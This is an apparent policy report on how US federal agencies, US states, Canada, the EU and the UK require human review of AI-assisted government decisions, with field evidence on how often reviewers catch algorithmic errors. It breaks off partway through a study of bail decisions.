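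Résumé screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but OPM says it is typically not high-impact under certain conditions. Suppose a job requires a year of experience managing budgets. The tool finds the relevant passages in an application and summarises them, with references to the originals. An official must read the whole application as well as the summary, compare the application with the requirement and justify her decision from the documents. She must be someone who would have reached the same result from the documents alone. The agency must also check the tool's accuracy by sampling, with particular attention to cases in which an applicant would be removed from consideration.

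If officials approve the AI's outputs without independently reviewing the record, the use "must be treated as high-impact", whatever the written procedure requires. OPM applies the same reasoning when a tool recommends rejecting someone. An official who only restates the tool's explanation has relied on the tool for the justification.

For tools that score candidates, OPM repeats the résumé conditions and adds another. Each score must be traceable to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers, so that an official can confirm that the plan produces that score. If the official cannot review how the tool reached the score, the agency should treat the use as high-impact even if she certifies the result. OPM lets her review the derivation "in summary form", but a summary may confirm the arithmetic behind a score of 82 out of 100 without showing whether the applicant deserved it.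 She still has to read the application, as the other conditions require.

The résumé conditions also limit how much time the tool can save. Suppose 400 people apply and an official needs 15 minutes to read each application, or 100 hours in all. Reading only the AI summaries, at two minutes each, would take her a little over 13 hours. That saving would appeal to an agency trying to meet the government's target of hiring within 80 days, but she would no longer be reading the full applications. The references may help her read them faster, but even at ten minutes each she would need about 67 hours. An agency that reports savings of 80% or more should have to explain how its officials are still reviewing the record.

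Documents can't fully prove that an official reached a conclusion independently, because an official swayed by a summary may still cite the right pages and believe the conclusion is her own. An agency could test for this with deliberately altered summaries, but OPM does not require it to. An agency that uses OPM's model form does commit to revisiting its determination if tests or audits show that the review controls are not working as documented.

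### How agencies classify their tools

In their 2025 inventories, agencies using the same definition of "high impact" applied the label to very different shares of their AI uses. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that it covered 59% of uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs, 36% at the Justice Department and 23% at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). At the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), it covered two of nearly 450 uses, and neither was yet in operation. In 2024, about 16% of uses across the government carried one of the two older labels.

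These percentages do not prove that HHS misclassified anything. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and OMB presumes that the medical functions of diagnostic software are high-impact. An agency that lists hundreds of minor office tools will also have a lower percentage than one that omits them. Still, health and safety is one of OMB's six interests, and FedScoop quotes outside analysts who were surprised by so small a number at a health department.

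HHS has changed its label for one tool. When the government separates a migrant child from a parent, border officials must send certain information about the parent to the department's Office of Refugee Resettlement. The information arrives as a block of free text, sometimes with required details missing. The office uses a system from the software company Palantir to extract the details and check that they are complete. HHS listed the system as safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025 it listed the system as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, reasoning that it is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points".

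That reason is plausible if staff compare the extracted details with the original notice. But if the tool records the wrong name for a father and staff search only the extracted data, they may not find him. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told FedScoop that the margin for error in such work is "extremely low".

The same office has a tool for its backlog of reports about the safety of children who have left its care. According to the 2024 inventory, the tool would recommend which reports to prioritise. A very similar 2025 entry mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and HHS determined that this use was not high-impact either. The office may have removed the ranking, which was the function most likely to determine which child gets help first, or it may have only rewritten the description, in which case the risk is unchanged.

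### What happened at the deadline

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the 3 April 2026 deadline. The Department of Labor said it had applied every required practice and had paused or discontinued any use that did not comply. Veterans Affairs completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including software that helps review colonoscopy results. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment.

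NASA said its only high-impact AI use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not completed. The Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records system, and its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The Department of Energy removed the label from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A general office assistant may well not be a principal basis for important decisions or actions, although that depends on how staff use it.

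Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos, even though it also classed the tool as not high-impact, which meant no waiver was needed.

Transportation, Commerce, Justice, HHS and DHS had neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory. DHS published its update in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS filled in most of the missing information about safeguards and retired a tool called Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had scored noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. It reclassified an airport-screening tool as high-impact. It also downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had published about that tool.

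DHS also moved a licence-plate tool back to the pilot stage, although Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had put it into operation in September 2025. Pilots qualify for the exemption only if they are limited in scale and duration, and the inventory contains no justification for the change. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology complained to FedScoop that "the file gets thinner" once DHS decides that a system is less risky than it first thought.

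ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) describes an inspector general's audit of five high-impact tools that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select its workload. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments completed under older guidance. The IRS promised to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to stop using tools that did not comply.

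The Small Business Administration's inspector general examined an AI pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the agency's inventory. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact even though its model could flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes detecting the fraudulent use of government services. The managers might have had a better argument that the tool was exempt as a pilot, provided that the chief AI officer had certified it. The agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses but has agreed to create one.

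### The dispute over Homeland Security

Before M-25-21, DHS was already relying on human review to avoid the stricter rules. Just Security reported that under the 2024 memorandum the department had classed some tools as not rights-impacting because a person reviewed the output. Just Security objected that the information could still be used in an investigation or prosecution, and that people tend to defer to automated outputs.

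In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, the stated reason for the exemption was that the AI only supported a decision.

The best-known example is ELITE, a Palantir tool that ICE uses to find people it may arrest or deport. According to its entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants that officers would otherwise struggle to find. DHS says it withheld the label mainly because the outputs are limited to addresses in a standard format and officers "review and validate" them before deciding what to do. It adds that enforcement decisions rest on the full investigation.

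If ELITE only copies an address from a warrant and an officer checks it against the warrant, the department has a good case. The tool would then resemble OPM's résumé summariser, because the officer could read the source document herself. But the same entry describes the outputs as "enriched leads", which officers sort to find the ones they can act on. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* reports that ELITE attaches confidence scores and that ICE uses it to direct enforcement, giving deployment to neighbourhoods priority over certainty about particular addresses.

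A score is much harder to validate than an address. An officer can check the warrant to see whether the software copied "14 Elm Street" correctly, but can't use it to confirm that a man has a 70% chance of still living there. If officers choose where to go because of such scores, the scores are a principal basis for that choice. The inventory entry omits how officers validate a lead and how often they reject one. Under OPM's standard for hiring, which does not bind DHS in enforcement, merely stating that review occurs would not be enough.

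Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that an officer who uses AI never judges independently, because the AI selects and frames information before she sees it and she cannot unsee it afterwards. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, also writes that DHS has declined to label its AI-driven immigration enforcement tools high-impact. This is overstated, because the department did apply the label to Hurricane Score and to Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 35 high-impact uses in law enforcement.

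The claim about independence is also too broad. A colleague's tip or an old police report also shapes how an officer interprets what they see, and if influence alone were enough, every source of information would be a principal basis for every decision it influenced. OPM's question about what justifies the decision is easier to apply.

Froude's example of the border surveillance towers is stronger. Each tower scans the landscape and alerts agents when it detects a moving object that is likely to be a person. DHS says the towers are not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

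An agent may well base an arrest on what she sees when she arrives, in which case the alert only started her inquiry. But if she had no other reason to go there, the alert was a principal basis for sending her. Whether the towers deserve the label then depends on whether an encounter with armed agents is itself a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Froude thinks it can be, and the department does not address the question in its stated reason.

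## What do US states, Canada, the UK and the European Union require?

M-25-21 applies only to the federal government. If a state, Canadian or European agency had refused Ruth Dale's claim, another law would determine whether a person had to look at it first. Some of these laws require an official to make the decision, while others do not require anyone to see the claim. They are easiest to compare by what triggers a review, what the reviewer must be able to do, and what happens if there is no review. Legislators have often been strict about one of these and careless about another. Montana, for example, requires a public employee to review almost any AI recommendation that could affect someone's rights, but sets no penalty for failing to do so.

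### New York's definition of human review

The New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2024), known as the LOADinG Act, defined "meaningful human review", which OMB avoided defining. The act described it as "review, oversight and control" of the automated process by one or more qualified people. These reviewers had to understand the system's risks, limitations and functions, be trained to use it, and have the authority to intervene, including the power to approve, deny or modify its recommendations or decisions.

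An auditor could check most of this from training records and software permissions, so it is easier to verify than "suitable" oversight. But the definition sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require the reviewer to open the original documents. It also refers to control of the "process", so an agency might have argued that a manager who supervised the system as a whole met the standard, even if nobody had read Dale's file.

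A state agency could not use or buy an automated decision-making system without continuing human review if the system's function related to delivering a public assistance benefit, would materially affect someone's rights, safety or welfare, or affected a right under a statute or the constitution. Unlike OMB, the legislators required review whether or not the system's output was a principal basis for the decision. An agency therefore couldn't have argued that the duty didn't apply because its caseworkers reviewed the output.

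The people responsible for review also had to sign an impact assessment at least every two years, and an agency had to stop using any system that the assessment showed to be biased. But the act set no penalty for agencies that ignored it and gave claimants no express right to sue.

None of this took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2024, but its main provisions were not due to apply for another year. New York governors often sign a bill after privately agreeing with legislative leaders on a second bill to amend it. Here, the second bill was the New York State Senate's *S. 822*, which deleted the definition of human review, the duty to provide it and the impact assessments. Hochul signed it on 14 February 2025, according to the newsletter Byte Back.

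In December 2025, Hochul signed a law that restored impact assessments and some human review, with a nearly identical definition, and covered local governments as well as state agencies. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) then repealed the article containing those rules. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracker, dates the repeal's enactment to 13 February 2026. The Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*, which traces the history of the four laws, concludes that neither version of the review requirement ever bound an agency.

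Descriptions of the law are often out of date, and at least one was wrong when it appeared. In June 2025, New York State United Teachers told legislators in *LOADing Act 2* (2025) that the February amendment required continuing human review of automated systems, but the amendment had removed that requirement.

### What New York kept

New York agencies must still publish lists of the AI tools they use in employment decisions, and the state must keep a public inventory of AI systems that directly affect the public. The inventory covers systems that influence eligibility for benefits, so Dale may learn from it that such a tool exists, but it gives her no right to have a person review her claim.

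The strongest surviving provisions protect public employees. Until July 2028, an agency may not use AI in a way that displaces them or transfers their existing duties to an AI system. This could also help claimants. If caseworkers now decide disability claims, an agency that let software refuse claims would probably be transferring one of the caseworkers' duties.

But a job protection is a poor substitute for a review requirement. The caseworker could formally keep her duty yet sign every recommendation without reading it, and she would need no training in the tool's weaknesses. The ban might not cover a new benefit with no existing staff, because there would be no current duties to transfer. The Manhattan Institute expects unions to enforce these protections through grievances and the state's labour relations board. It has found no reported dispute under the law so far.

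The institute, a think tank that wants governments to automate more, also objects that the law blocks AI from almost any task civil servants now perform. This is an overstatement, because the protections cover only AI systems that directly affect the public and exclude basic rule-based automation. The institute accepts that a drafting assistant might fall outside them. It is more convincing when it predicts that cautious agency lawyers will interpret undefined terms such as "displacement" broadly.

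### Montana's short rule

Montana has the most direct review requirement of the five states discussed here. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Required review* (2025), if an AI system produces a recommendation or decision that "could impact the rights, duties, or privileges and immunities of a person", somebody must review it, and a "human in an appropriate responsible position" must be able to reject or change it. The rule covers state and local government. It applies to recommendations as well as decisions, so an agency can't avoid it by calling a tool advisory.

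The Montana Legislature's *HB 178* (2025), which created the rule, requires this person to be a state officer or public employee, so a software supplier's staff do not qualify. She also needs "reasonable training in the uses and limitations of artificial intelligence systems" and a position that lets her modify or reject the use of the system. New York's definition required knowledge of the particular system, but in Montana a general course on AI might be enough, even if it did not cover the tool that keeps misreading holiday pay.

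The threshold for review is very low. If a city used machine learning to identify unpaid parking fines, each result could affect someone's duty to pay, so an employee would apparently have to review every one. But the law covers only systems based on machine learning, so a program that refused claims by applying fixed rules would be exempt, even if it made more mistakes.

HB 178 also doesn't specify when the review must happen, how thorough it must be or what a person can do if it never happened. Dale might argue in an ordinary appeal that the agency had acted unlawfully, but the act wouldn't automatically cancel the refusal.

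### Texas, Kentucky and Maryland

Texas uses the federal phrase "principal basis" in a different role. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, in force since September 2025, creates a category of "heightened scrutiny" AI for systems specifically intended to make, or be a "controlling factor" in, a consequential decision about access to a government service. A controlling factor is either the principal basis for the decision or something "capable of altering the outcome".

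An output is the principal basis, under the Texas definition, if an agency uses it without human review or without "meaningful consideration by a human". A caseworker who signs without thinking therefore doesn't change the tool's status. Even a careful caseworker may not, because a recommendation she takes seriously is still capable of altering the outcome. This closes the gap in M-25-21 that lets an agency use human review to avoid the stricter rules. (The drafting is circular in places, since the definition of "principal basis" presupposes a heightened scrutiny system.)

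The Texas category excludes AI intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, prepare for an assessment or detect patterns in past decisions. A tool that summarises Dale's file might qualify as preparatory, but one that recommends refusal would be much less likely to.

Being in the category does not guarantee that a person reviews each decision. The statute directs the state's Department of Information Resources to write a code of ethics that addresses human oversight, and state agencies and local governments must adopt that code. GovTech reports that the department's board adopted the AI rules in February 2026. According to the University of Texas at El Paso's summary, *TAC219 General Information*, people must be able to review a system's inputs and outputs and disable it if it produces harmful or inaccurate results. This is weaker than requiring someone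 to review the outputs. Higher-risk systems need enhanced oversight.

As written, Texas's law has better enforcement than Montana's. The attorney general can seek a court order to stop a violation and must provide a web page for complaints. An agency can cancel a supplier's contract if the supplier ignores two notices, each of which allows about a month to respond. Dale could complain and request an explanation, but none of these measures would restore her benefit. She also couldn't read the impact assessment, which Texas keeps confidential.

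The Kentucky General Assembly's *Duties of Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee*, in force since March 2025, requires the committee to write policies that require people to review and intervene in all outcomes from generative and high-risk AI, "dependent on the use case and potential risk". The committee can therefore decide that a light check is enough for some uses. The law defines high-risk AI as AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision, with exceptions much like those in Texas.

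Kentucky's more distinctive requirement is that when an AI system makes a decision about a citizen, the agency must disclose how it used AI and how far people were involved in validating and overseeing the decision. The agency must also make an appeal readily available. An official who has to describe the review publicly has some reason to make sure it happened. The effect will depend on how much detail agencies give, since "staff review all decisions" would tell the citizen very little.

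Maryland relies on inventories and assessments. The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024* (2024) requires state bodies to list their high-risk systems and report whether each one makes decisions independently or only supports them. A system can count as high-risk if its output is only "a basis" for a significant decision, a lower threshold than OMB's "principal basis". The preamble, which is not binding, urges designers to consider when people should have a human alternative. The state's technology department writes the detailed policies.

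### Could Washington override these state laws?

Federal efforts to override state AI laws have so far mostly exempted states' rules for their own use of AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override many of those laws, but not the ones on governments' own procurement and use of AI. The White House kept this exception in its National Policy Framework of March 2026.

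The order's exception applies only to the proposed bill and is not in the task force's instructions, so a lawsuit against a state's rules for its own agencies is possible in theory. This would be unusual, because these rules govern how public employees do their jobs and mostly don't regulate private developers. An executive order also can't repeal a state statute.

### Canada's four impact levels

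Canada's federal government bases its requirements for human involvement on the harm a system could cause. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of officials making administrative decisions about people or businesses, so it also covers decision-support tools.

Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns it to one of four levels:

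- Level I: little or no impact, with effects that are brief and reversible
- Level II: moderate impact, with effects that are likely to be short-term and reversible
- Level III: high impact, with effects that are ongoing and hard to reverse
- Level IV: very high impact, with effects that are permanent and irreversible

The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Staff also need more training as the level rises.

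This is the clearest threshold in any of the laws discussed here, and it considers whether an agency can undo the harm. But deciding which level applies is difficult. A department might place a refused disability benefit at Level II because it can pay the arrears if Dale wins her appeal, while Dale could reply that the arrears will not get her flat back.

A system reaches Level III when its score exceeds 50%. Under the government's guidance, a department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards can deduct 15% from its raw impact score. A system with a raw score of 55% would then fall to Level II, which doesn't require a person to make the final decision. The deduction is a reasonable reward for good testing and consultation, but a department just above the threshold could use its other safeguards to justify having no human decision-maker.

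The directive is an internal government policy, so the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, deals with departments that do not comply. An applicant who disputes a decision has to use the normal appeal or ask the Federal Court to review it. The department must explain the decision and tell her about any available recourse, which should make either route easier. The directive does not cover provincial agencies.

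### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person doesn't object.

Three exceptions allow automated decisions: when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, and when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need the third. For the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22 requires that the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a national law authorises the automation, that law must supply the safeguards, so their strength may vary between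 countries.

An automated decision also may not be based on health data, such as Dale's medical records, unless she explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, again with safeguards.

Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, an agency cannot avoid it by having someone approve decisions as a formality. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

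The Court of Justice addressed a related loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score.

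The court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid the duties attached to automated decisions, and the bank might be unable to explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling applies most naturally when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it, such as when a tax authority sends fraud scores to a benefits agency. When a single agency runs the tool and decides the claim, the main question is instead whether the caseworker took a meaningful part in the decision. Dale's lawyer could still use the court's reasoning about heavy reliance, but the court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes heavy.

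Regulators can enforce Article 22 with fines of up to €20 million, or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides whether regulators can fine its public authorities. A claimant can also seek compensation in court.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that the contract exception can apply even if a person could have made the decision. It is separate from the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026, and it will take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. It would affect lenders more than benefits agencies, which rarely rely on contracts with claimants.

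### The AI Act's oversight rules

The EU's AI Act regulates how AI systems are designed and used. Its high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, along with some uses in policing, migration and critical infrastructure. The classification depends mainly on a system's intended use, so a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a caseworker signs off on its results.

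Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

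These provisions give the fullest account of what a reviewer needs, but they don't generally require anyone to approve each output. An agency could have trained staff monitor a benefits system and intervene in unusual cases, if this was effective and proportionate to the risk. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to any refusal that nobody had reviewed.

The one firm rule on the number of reviewers covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd. The agency may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Governments are most likely to use such systems in those fields, so the exception could greatly reduce the rule's effect.

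The AI Act also has exceptions for narrow, preparatory and similar tasks, and the Texas and Kentucky exceptions closely resemble them. But under the Act, a system in a high-risk category cannot use the exceptions if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as their work, health or behaviour. A tool that predicts whether Dale is working would probably be profiling her. Neither state's exception, as enacted, includes this limit.

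The oversight duties for these uses were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For high-risk AI built into regulated products, they apply from August 2028. The original act gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for many systems already in use. An official relying on an AI recommendation in a benefit claim therefore has to comply with the GDPR but not yet with Articles 14 and 26.

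### The UK's meaningful involvement test

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. European regulators had already set out this test in guidelines, and the Act writes it into statute.

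Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The act doesn't specify how long a reviewer needs, what she must read or how often she should disagree. Ministers can make regulations describing cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. They could use this power to set a demanding standard or a fairly superficial one.

The act is more permissive than the EU's rule once a decision counts as automated. For most personal data, organisations may now make significant automated decisions if they give the person affected information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

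Health data still has stricter protection. An agency using Dale's medical records could automate the refusal only with her explicit consent, or if a law required or authorised the decision and there was a substantial public interest. A contract can take the place of the law, but is unlikely to matter here. The legal authority may already exist for many British benefits, because the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make decisions that an official would otherwise make. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can order an organisation to comply or fine it.

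### Ruth Dale's refusal under each law

Suppose each government runs its own disability benefit and uses the tool that wrongly counted Dale's holiday pay as wages. The outcome depends on what the caseworker did.

If the tool sent the refusal without involving anyone, Montana's agency would have broken the law. Canada's agency would have too if the system was at Level III or IV, but not at Level II. The EU and UK agencies would need legal authority that covered automated decisions using health data. In New York, the refusal might violate the ban on transferring employees' duties, though a union would be better placed than Dale to bring that claim. The Texas statute doesn't expressly forbid the refusal, but the agency would have to comply with the state's code and minimum standards. In Kentucky, whether the refusal was legal would depend on the committee's policies, but the agency would have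 to disclose how far people were involved and offer an appeal.

Suppose a caseworker signed the recommendation after twenty seconds without opening the file. The UK test deals with this most directly, because it is hard to call her involvement meaningful. An EU regulator would probably reach the same result under the guidelines. In Texas, the tool would be the principal basis for the refusal. Montana's agency could argue that a trained employee reviewed the recommendation and was free to reject it, and a court would have to decide whether twenty seconds was a review. Canada's department could also argue that a person made the final decision, but Dale might still win a court challenge there if the department couldn't justify the result.

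Finally, suppose the caseworker read the whole file, including the employer's letter, and refused the claim anyway. Article 22 and the UK's automated-decision rules would no longer apply, because a person had taken a real part in the decision. Dale would still have an ordinary appeal, probably a strong one. From December 2027, the AI Act would also cover a newly introduced tool here, and Texas would still require notice that the agency had used it.

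The timing also matters to Dale, who needs the money for her May rent. European and British law guarantee human intervention, but it can come after the refusal, when she asks for it, and that may be too late to pay the rent. Canada's rule for Levels III and IV requires a person to be involved before the refusal goes out. Montana's probably does too, although the statute doesn't specify the timing.

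| Law | What triggers review | What the reviewer must be able to do | What follows if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, law in force | No general trigger; agencies may not transfer employees' existing duties to AI | No standard | Possible labour dispute; no specific remedy for the claimant |
| Montana | An AI recommendation or decision that could affect a person's rights or duties | Reject or modify it, with reasonable training in AI | No penalty or remedy in the act |
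| Texas | No direct duty to review each case; stricter rules for AI that could alter a consequential decision | Review inputs and outputs and disable the system, under the state code | The attorney general may seek a court order |
| Kentucky | Generative or high-risk AI, with review scaled to use and risk | Review and intervene, as state policy specifies | No specific penalty in the section; an appeal must be available for consequential AI decisions |
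| Canada, federal | Impact Level III or IV | Make the final decision | Internal government measures; appeal or court review |
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Change the decision after considering the relevant data | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies; possible fines and compensation |
| EU, AI Act from December 2027 | A high-risk use, such as assessing benefit eligibility | Understand, disregard or reverse outputs and stop the system; two people must confirm most remote biometric matches | Penalties, with national rules on fines for public bodies |
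| UK | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene when the person asks, and consider her challenge | Unlawful without the safeguards; the regulator may issue orders or fines |

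## How often do human reviewers catch an AI system's errors?

Nobody has found a general rate at which human reviewers catch an AI system's errors, though legislators who require human review usually assume that reviewers will notice them. Officials changed fewer than 1% of the outputs they saw in one field study and more than half in another, and it is hard to tell how many of those changes were improvements.

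Assessing human review requires both the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the false override rate, which is the share of right outputs that they reject. A reviewer with a high catch rate can still do more harm than good if she rejects too many right outputs.

### Green's case against human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches depend on people being able to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, which the great majority of studies find they cannot do reliably.

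Some of his evidence shows people accepting a system's output too often. He cites a 2020 publication by Fussey and Murray on live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the system's matches correct at three times the true rate. If 20 of every 100 matches were correct, for example, the officers would have judged 60 correct. He also cites evidence that people reject recommendations too often. In several parts of the United States, judges have often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

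Green also gives a reason to expect human review to fail. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to correct its predictions, even though judging the quality of a prediction can be harder than making one.

That reasoning is persuasive for forecasts but weaker for facts. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will miss a court date next month, but a caseworker can look up what Ruth Dale's April payment was for if the payslip is in the file. A tool may be more accurate than caseworkers on average and still make mistakes that any of them could spot with the right document. Even so, people do miss such errors. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that Green describes as clearly incorrect.

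Green wants agencies to prove that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. He acknowledges one study in which staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Staff at the Polish job centres, by contrast, overrode almost nothing.

### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles according to their "employment potential". The profile determined what help they could apply for. The program put about a third of them in the lowest profile, and most of those people were offered no support. It scored 24 items, eight taken from existing records and 16 filled in by a counsellor during an interview.

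Counsellors could change the profile the program produced but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Many clearly knew about the option, since 49.3% had used it at least once. But a counsellor who used it had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff mostly lacked the time to consider each result and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the counsellor's questions.

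Reviewers agreed with the program 99.4% of the time, but it was probably right less often than that. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the program's data on unemployed people were unreliable and that its designers had misapplied a psychometric model. The designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. These findings don't establish how many profiles were wrong.

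The figure of 0.58% also understates the counsellors' influence, because much of it came before the program produced a profile. They had to fit each answer into a fixed list, and the list of 22 reasons why someone was finding it hard to take up work did not include homelessness. One counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" if the person's main problem was having no address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the scoring. An official who can choose the inputs can often get the result she wants without overriding anything, so an auditor who counts overrides will miss this influence.

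Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because the government, not parliament, had decided which data it used. The government then decided to scrap the system.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's history with public services. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that the child will have to leave home, it labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, though a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

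For part of this period, a software fault made some database queries return zero when they should have found a record, so the score on the worker's screen was sometimes too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the correct ones with those the workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 calls, leaving out those that workers had no choice about, such as reports of sexual abuse.

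Workers investigated 66% of the calls that carried the mandatory label and rejected the label on the other 34%. They investigated 57% of the calls that carried it by mistake, so they rejected 43% of the wrong labels. They must therefore have rejected fewer than 34% of the right ones.

Workers did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, against about 30% of the rest. The later visits suggest this was good judgement. More than half of the investigated families in that range whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. When the score was too high, workers clearly resisted it only in the top band.

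This is the most encouraging field evidence for human review, although the workers may not have noticed the errors. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the history missing from the score. A worker who formed her own view from those sources would often have ended up closer to the correct score than to the displayed one, without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had shown the values behind each score, but add that workers might equally have trusted those values and stopped checking the records. The staff protected many children from the tool's errors, but this didn't get the tool repaired.

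A "wrong" score here also means one that differs from the correctly calculated score, which can itself be wrong about a child. Because the researchers analysed past decisions, they could not test which features of the job made the difference. They point to the workers' access to original records and their experience of screening calls before the tool existed. Staff hired after the tool was introduced might not do as well.

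Their review of earlier research helps explain why studies of reviewers seem to contradict each other. Most studies where people follow bad advice involve tasks with a discoverable answer, such as identifying a cockpit fault or making a medical diagnosis. Most studies where people reject good advice involve forecasts, where even an excellent model is often wrong and people stop trusting it after seeing it fail.

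### Bail decisions in Wisconsin and Utah

Forecasts are also harder to check for errors. When a judge sets cash bail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released without it, so researchers can't simply count the judge's mistakes.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, partly avoids this problem. The Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, estimates whether a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns these estimates into a recommendation for either cash bail or release without a deposit. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests in which chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation.

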